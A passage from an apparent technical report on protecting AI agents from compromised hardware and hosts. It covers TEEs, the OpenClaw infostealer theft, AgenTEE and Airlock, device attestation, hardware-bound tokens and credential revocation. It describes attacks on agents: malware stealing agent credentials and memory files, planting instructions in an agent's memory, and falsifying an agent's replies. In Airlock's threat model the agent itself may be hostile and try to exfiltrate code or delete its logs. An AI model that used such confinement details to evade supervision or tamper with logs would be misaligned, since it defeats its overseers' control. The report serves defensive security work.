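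Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator. Their examples include BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks on the Ethereum blockchain, where a dishonest operator could secretly trade ahead of users. The objection holds for deployments like this, but excluding physical attacks is sound when the person with physical access has no reason to cheat, or when the customer already trusts that person for other reasons.

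| Deployment | Who has physical access | Is the exclusion reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs agents on its own guarded servers and fears remote intruders | The company | Yes |
| A company rents a confidential VM and fears other tenants or a hacked hypervisor | The cloud provider | Yes, if the company checks that the machine belongs to the provider |
| A company rents a confidential VM and fears the provider's technicians or a government that can enter the data centre | The people it fears | No |
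| A regulator wants proof of how an AI company runs agents on the company's own servers | The company under examination | No |
| An open network accepts machines from strangers | The strangers | No |

The web shop belongs in the second row. Its main threat is intruders, since a cloud provider that stole one GitHub token would be risking its whole business. In the third row, a TEE still means that an insider has to bring a device to the server instead of reading its memory remotely. That makes theft harder across thousands of machines, but a single valuable target remains exposed.

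For cases like the regulator's, *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends moving the machine to a neutral third party that gains nothing from forging evidence or stealing the company's data. It suggests cloud providers, whose guarded and often undisclosed data centres are hard for either side to enter. A provider that has invested in the AI company would be a poor choice.

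## Agents on compromised laptops, phones and servers

Most of the hardware attacks in the previous section require physical access or control of a server's host. An attacker who wants a developer's GitHub token can often steal it more easily by installing ordinary malware on her laptop. The amount of control he has over the device then determines what he can do to her agent.

### Three degrees of compromise

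- In a user-level compromise, the attacker's program runs under the user's account. On a laptop, it can usually read her files and browser sessions, and start or stop her programs.
- In an operating-system compromise, the attacker controls the kernel. He can read the memory of every ordinary program, record what she types and change what appears on the screen.
- In a firmware or hardware compromise, he controls code that runs beneath the operating system, or the chips themselves. Reinstalling the operating system may not remove him.

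User-level malware usually does less damage on a phone, because Android and iOS give each app its own storage, which other apps normally cannot read. A user may still grant a malicious app broad permissions, such as reading the screen. On a server, an intruder who exploits a flaw in a web application often gets only that application's account at first, but that is enough to reach an agent running under the same account.

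The table shows what each protection is still worth to the user.

| Protection | User-level malware | Control of the operating system | Control of firmware or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sandbox | Confines the agent unless the malware changes its settings, but does not keep the malware away from the agent's files | Nothing | Nothing |
| Virtual machine | Confines the agent, but the malware can usually read the virtual machine's disk | Nothing | Nothing |
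| Hardware-held key | The attacker cannot copy the key but can often use it | The same | The same, unless he breaks into the chip that holds the key |
| TEE on the device | Memory stays secret and the software unaltered, but requests and replies are exposed outside it | The same, and the attacker can also stop it | Nothing, if the TEE depends on the part he controls |
| Execution on another machine | The remote runtime stays intact, but the malware can use the user's login to it | The same, and the attacker can falsify what she sees | The same, possibly until she replaces the device |

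A virtual machine is a strong barrier against the code inside it, but a laptop usually stores it in files the user owns. Malware running under the user's account can copy those files, along with any credentials in them. Running the virtual machine under a separate account would prevent this.

### The OpenClaw theft

In February 2026, the security firm Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied a user's OpenClaw files. The malware was an infostealer, a program that collects passwords, browser sessions and documents and sends them to its operator. Alon Gal, the firm's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer active since late 2018. The malware searched the disk for sensitive file types and certain folder names, and had no component written for OpenClaw.

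Several of the stolen files concern OpenClaw's gateway, the program through which the user and her devices reach the agent.

| File | What it held | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` | An email address, the location of the workspace and the gateway's access token | Connect to the agent as an authorised client, if he can reach the gateway over the network |
| `device.json` | The device's public and private keys | Sign messages as the victim's device |
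| `soul.md` | The agent's instructions about its own behaviour | Learn what the agent may do without asking |
| `AGENTS.md` and `MEMORY.md` | Further instructions and the agent's notes | Read whatever the agent had recorded |

Hudson Rock published images of the stolen files, so the theft is well supported, but the consequences it described are mostly inferred. The firm wrote that the device key could "potentially" let a thief pass device checks and access encrypted logs or paired cloud services, but it demonstrated neither. It inferred that the memory files probably held private messages and calendar entries, because the instructions in `soul.md` were for the agent to be bold about reading and organising. Its claim that the files could lead to a total compromise of the victim's digital identity came from its own AI tool. The firm specialises in infostealers, so it benefits when people take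 them seriously.

The security firm SecurityScorecard found hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, according to The Hacker News. A thief with the token for one of these installations could connect to its gateway directly.

OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises users to assume anything in the program's folder may contain secrets. The folder can hold logins for messaging services, long-lived tokens for outside tools, and transcripts containing passwords the user has pasted. OpenClaw recommends restricting the files to the user's account and encrypting the whole disk. Neither measure stops an infostealer, because it runs under that account while the disk is unlocked. OpenClaw's advice to run agents under a separate account is more useful against infostealers.

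The malware in this case copied files, but similar malware could also change them. OpenClaw tells users to treat anyone who can modify the folder as a trusted operator. Malware with write access could therefore plant instructions in the agent's memory, as in the self-state attacks described earlier.

Hudson Rock predicted that malware developers would soon write components that target AI agents. Within eight months, security firms were describing infostealers that look specifically for AI accounts. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports Symantec's finding that Aoki can steal keys and tokens for coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini. *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) reports Check Point Research's finding that Aokigahara looks for Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot sessions,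 as well as cloud credentials. The similar names suggest that the two may be related.

*Anthropic Warning* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes attackers who took over logged-in Claude browser sessions and used up the victims' paid allowances. That harm is limited, but a session connected to a user's email or code would give the attacker access to those too.

### Why an agent cannot certify its own host

Suppose the developer asks her agent whether the laptop is infected. The agent runs a command that lists all active programs. The command gets the list from the kernel, and an attacker who controls the kernel can leave his own program out. The agent then reports that it found nothing. If it does notice something, the attacker can change its reply before the developer reads it.

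Running the model on a remote server does not solve this, because everything the model learns about the laptop comes from the laptop. Signing the reply doesn't help either, since the attacker can have the laptop sign the altered version.

If a compromised laptop gives an agent the same information as a clean one, the agent will reach the same verdict on both, as with the two memory notes in the section on runtime checks. An agent that raises a false alarm on 2% of clean laptops would therefore detect an attacker who imitates a clean laptop perfectly only 2% of the time. A more intelligent model would not help, because it would still lack the information needed to tell the two apart.

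Few attackers can imitate a clean laptop in every detail. User-level malware cannot change the information the kernel returns, so an agent that searches carefully may well find it. Any signs of compromise the agent finds are worth investigating, but finding none is only weak evidence that no attacker controls the kernel. A stronger check needs something the host cannot fake, such as a signature from a key it cannot use freely.

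### The malicious-host problem around 2000

Computer scientists studied a similar problem in the late 1990s with mobile agents, programs that moved between computers, taking their data with them. In a typical example, an agent visited several airlines' servers to find the cheapest flight. Each server could read the customer's maximum price, delete a competitor's offer or change the agent's decision. Researchers called this the malicious-host problem and tried to solve it with encrypted computation, timing and trusted hardware.

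Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin proposed encrypted computation for mobile agents in 1998. The host runs the agent's calculation without being able to read it. Some encryption methods make this possible because multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

E(m) · E(n) = E(m + n)

Suppose the owner wants the host to calculate *ax* + *b* for the host's own number *x*, without revealing *a* or *b*. She sends E(a) and E(b), and the host calculates

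E(a)ˣ · E(b) = E(ax + b)

With *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and *x* = 4, the host returns an encrypted 17. It never learns any of the owner's numbers or the result.

Sander and Tschudin could do this for polynomials and ratios of polynomials. In 2009, Craig Gentry showed how to do it for any calculation, but such methods remain far too slow for most uses of a large language model. Even with a fast method, the host would still choose *x*, so an airline could lie about its price. The result would also be encrypted, so the agent would have to send it home before anyone could act on it.

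In the same year as Sander and Tschudin, Fritz Hohl proposed that an agent's owner scramble its code and have its credentials expire before an attacker could work out what the code does. But nobody could reliably estimate how long an attacker would need. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can scramble every program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs do.

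Other researchers later used timing to check a remote machine. The machine has to calculate a checksum over its own memory as quickly as possible, and software that hides a change needs extra steps, which delay the result. This method requires precise knowledge of the machine and a predictable connection. If the calculation takes one second and hiding the change adds 1%, or 10 milliseconds, a 20-millisecond variation in the network can conceal the delay. A compromised machine could also get the answer from a faster one.

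Trusted hardware was the most general proposal. Each host would contain a tamper-resistant processor with a certified key, and the owner would encrypt the agent so that only this processor could run it. Such processors were expensive and slow. Modern trusted execution environments (TEEs) have largely solved both problems, but owners still have to trust the manufacturer, and the host can still feed the agent false information.

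### AgenTEE

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the hardware approach to agents that run entirely on a phone or similar device. The paper argues that existing phone protections don't suit agents. Arm's TrustZone, designed for small services from the manufacturer such as login checks and copy protection for films, has limited memory and is hard for outside developers to use. Android can also run virtual machines that its kernel cannot read, but their security depends on Android's hypervisor.

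AgenTEE uses the confidential VMs of Arm's CCA, which the section on TEEs introduced. This takes a hypervisor of about 300,000 lines out of the trusted computing base and relies on a firmware monitor of about 27,000 lines instead. The agent's harness, the language model and outside applications each get their own confidential VM:

1. The device loads a public image, without secrets, into each VM.
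2. Each VM opens an encrypted connection to its owner, such as the company that developed the model, and sends an attestation report.
3. The owner checks the report and sends the model's weights, the agent's private prompts or other secrets.
4. The VMs attest one another and exchange data through memory that the phone's operating system cannot read.
5. An ordinary app passes the user's requests to the agent and displays the replies.

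Abdollahi and colleagues assume that AgenTEE's users trust their own device and the operating system that carries their requests. An attacker who controls the operating system cannot read the model's weights or the agent's prompts, but can read the user's questions and replace the answers. AgenTEE mainly protects companies' property from the phone and its owner, and does much less to protect the owner from malware.

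No processor with CCA was commercially available, so the researchers used OpenCCA, a prototype that imitates CCA on a cheap development board. They tested a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two small models. With the smaller model, a chatbot reply took a median of 98.3 seconds, compared with 93.5 seconds when the agent and model ran as ordinary processes. The overhead was below 5.15% in every test.

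This percentage may not apply to a fast phone. The replies took one and a half to eight minutes, almost all of it spent on the model's calculations, so a fixed communication delay was a small share of the total. A phone with an AI accelerator would generate the reply much faster, which would make the same delay a larger share. The measurements also covered only the exchange between agent and model, not a full task with tools.

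### Airlock

Airlock, which has the same lead author, assumes that the agent itself may be hostile. In its threat model, the attacker controls everything in the agent's virtual machine (VM), including the kernel, and the host may be helping the attacker. Ordinary OpenShell would not withstand this, because it relies on the host to keep the agent and its supervisor apart. Putting both into one confidential VM would protect them from the host, but the supervisor would then share the agent's kernel, which the attacker controls.

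Abdollahi and colleagues therefore use two confidential VMs, one for the agent and one for the supervisor. Suppose an attacker takes over the first of these on a machine that runs the web shop's agent:

- He tries to send the source code to his own server. The agent's VM has no network device, only a channel to the supervisor's VM, and the supervisor refuses the connection.
- He looks for the GitHub token and finds a placeholder. The real token is in the supervisor's VM.
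- He tries to share memory with the host so that the host can pass data on. The firmware has removed all such memory and refuses to add more.
- He tries to delete the record of these attempts, but the supervisor's VM keeps the log.

The firmware enforces the link between the two VMs. Each VM has a policy that identifies the other by its measurement. The firmware creates their shared memory only if the policies agree, and nobody can change the policies afterwards. The attestation report includes both policies, so an outside service can check that a request comes from an agent under Airlock's control. A travel website, for example, could ask for the report before accepting a booking.

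The file rules look weaker than the network rules. Airlock allows or denies a file request partly based on the account that made it, and the kernel of the agent's VM reports that account. An attacker who controls this kernel could probably pass off the agent's requests as the administrator's and so avoid the stricter rules for the agent. The rules for the administrator would still apply, and the attacker could not reach files outside the folder that the supervisor's VM shares.

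Airlock also copies its log to a ledger run by Microsoft that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has stored a record of it. File operations can proceed before their records are stored, and Airlock uploads those records every two seconds. An attacker who later takes over the supervisor's VM as well can falsify new entries and suppress the last few seconds of file records, but cannot change entries already in the ledger.

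#### Speed on a development board

Abdollahi and colleagues also used OpenCCA for their speed tests. The board lacks some of CCA's protection hardware, so they call the results a best-effort approximation.

| Test | Compared with | Without Airlock | With Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal between two VMs and its reply | Signals that pass through the host | 38.5 µs | 9.9 µs |
| A 64-byte message and its echo | Two programs in one VM | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
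| A 256 KB message and its echo | Two programs in one VM | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
| Local work per task | OpenShell in one VM | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| Whole task | OpenShell in one VM | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |

Signals are faster because the firmware delivers them directly rather than through the host, which also hides most of this activity from the host. Large transfers fare worse, but even with the 51–70% loss of throughput mentioned earlier, the two VMs exchanged at least 4.1 gigabits per second, enough to send a megabyte of text in about two milliseconds.

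The researchers ran OpenClaw with a remote model on 12 complete tasks, six times in each set-up. Airlock made the tasks take only 7% longer on average, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The ledger added another 3.6 seconds, bringing the total increase to about 11%. Saving small pieces of data securely to disk was the slowest operation, taking 2.5 times as long as without Airlock, so Airlock might slow a database more than it slowed these tasks. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

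The evaluation measured Airlock's speed, and the argument that it is secure is based on an analysis of its design. Airlock also requires changes to Arm's firmware, so device makers would have to adopt it. Versions for Intel and AMD processors would need those companies' cooperation.

On a compromised laptop, Airlock has a gap similar to AgenTEE's. It relies on the user's policies and credentials arriving through an authenticated route. If the developer types them on a laptop whose operating system an attacker controls, the attacker can copy the credentials or submit a weaker policy before Airlock receives anything. To avoid this, the developer would have to set up the agent from another device.

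### What a remote service can check

Malware on the laptop does not control GitHub or the shop's payment provider, so these services can still limit the damage. They can require evidence about the device, limit how useful a stolen credential is, and require confirmation from outside the laptop.

#### Attestation of phones and laptops

Android phones can prove that a key belongs to genuine hardware:

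1. The service sends the app a nonce.
2. The app asks the phone to create a key in its TEE or security chip.
3. The hardware issues a certificate that contains the nonce, the phone's security-update level and whether it started an approved operating system. Google's root key vouches for the certificate.
4. The service checks all this and stores the public key for later requests.

The certificate also names the app, but Android supplies that name, so an attacker who controls the operating system can falsify it. Google offers a simpler service, Play Integrity, which returns a verdict on the app and the device. On recent versions of Android, its strictest verdict requires hardware evidence and a security update from the past year. Modified phones have passed such checks with leaked attestation keys until Google revoked the keys.

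Apple's App Attest creates a key in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine device. Apple acknowledges in its documentation that App Attest cannot reliably identify a device with a compromised operating system. For company-managed Macs, a different Apple service can certify the serial number, the system version and whether important protections are on. Windows laptops can use their TPM as described earlier.

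All of these checks would probably miss an infection like the one Hudson Rock found. An infostealer running under the user's account changes neither the firmware nor the operating system, so the device still starts correctly and passes.

#### A key that nobody can copy

A service can make stolen tokens less useful by binding them to a key in the device's hardware. When the developer logs in, the laptop's security chip creates a key pair, and the service records the public key with her session. The service then issues tokens that last only a few minutes. To get each new token, the laptop has to sign a nonce with the private key. Device Bound Session Credentials, a method that Google developed for browsers, works this way. DPoP, an extension of the OAuth login standard, requires a signature with every request.

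An infostealer that copies such a token from the disk gets a few minutes of access at most. But malware that stays on the laptop doesn't need to copy the key. Suppose the shop's agent issues refunds, and the payment service accepts only requests signed with the agent's hardware key:

1. The malware writes a request for a £200 refund to the attacker's account.
2. It asks the security chip to sign the request, as the agent's harness would. The chip usually receives only a hash, so it cannot tell what the request is for.
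3. The payment service finds the right key, the right device and a fresh signature.
4. The service pays.

If the service allows ten £200 refunds an hour, the attacker can take £16,000 in an eight-hour day without having the key. If the service enforced a daily limit of £500, the attacker could take no more than that in a day.

| Credential | While the malware is active | After the developer has removed it |
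|---|---|---|
| Long-lived token in a file | The attacker can use it from any computer | He can use it until it expires or somebody revokes it |
| Five-minute token, renewed with a secret in a file | The same | The same, because he also copied the secret |
| Five-minute token, renewed with a hardware key | He can renew it through the laptop | He has access for five minutes at most |

Signing every request can close the last gap, as long as each signature covers a new nonce from the service. Otherwise, the malware can have the chip sign requests in advance for later use.

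Some chips can require a fingerprint or a touch before each signature, which stops the malware from signing while the developer is away. But when she approves what she thinks is a code change, an attacker who controls the screen may have substituted a different request. Frequent approvals would also defeat the purpose of an agent that works on its own.

#### Confirmation on a second device

The payment service can send the details of an unusual refund to the developer's phone and wait for her approval. The phone shows the amount and the recipient, and signs exactly those details with its own key. Malware on the laptop can submit a false refund but cannot change what the phone displays.

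Approving an agent's requests on a phone works only if the phone shows what will actually happen. If it shows only "Approve this request?", the user can't tell that malware on the laptop has substituted a different request. It must also be impossible to give the approval from the laptop. If the laptop mirrors the phone's screen or receives its text messages, the malware may be able to approve its own request. For an agent that makes hundreds of small requests, the service should require approval only for the few that could do serious damage.

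#### Revocation

After a theft like the OpenClaw case, the developer has to make the stolen credentials worthless. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* gives the following order:

1. Stop the gateway, make it unreachable from other machines and restrict who may send messages to the agent.
2. Replace the gateway's token or password, the secrets on every machine that connects to it, and all keys for models and messaging services.
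3. Check the logs, the transcripts and recent changes to the settings.

She should create the new credentials on a clean device, because malware still on the laptop would steal them too. She also needs to revoke the stolen device key, since changing a password leaves that key valid.

Replacing a stolen credential does not always lock the attacker out. GitLab's *GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw before version 2026.3.31 that left existing connections open after a user replaced a device's token. GitLab's *GHSA-xmxx-7p24-h892* (2026) describes a related flaw in which a running gateway could keep accepting an old token until someone restarted it. OpenClaw advises stopping the gateway before replacing a credential. This closes existing connections, and the gateway loads the new settings when it starts again.

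Outside services can have the same delay. Some verify a token's signature and expiry date but don't check with the issuer whether it has been revoked, so a revoked token works until it expires. A thief can use a five-minute token for at most five minutes after it is revoked, but may be able to use a 30-day token for up to a month.

Revocation also does not protect the transcripts and memory files the thief has already copied. OpenClaw recommends deleting old transcripts the user no longer needs, which leaves less for any later infostealer to copy.
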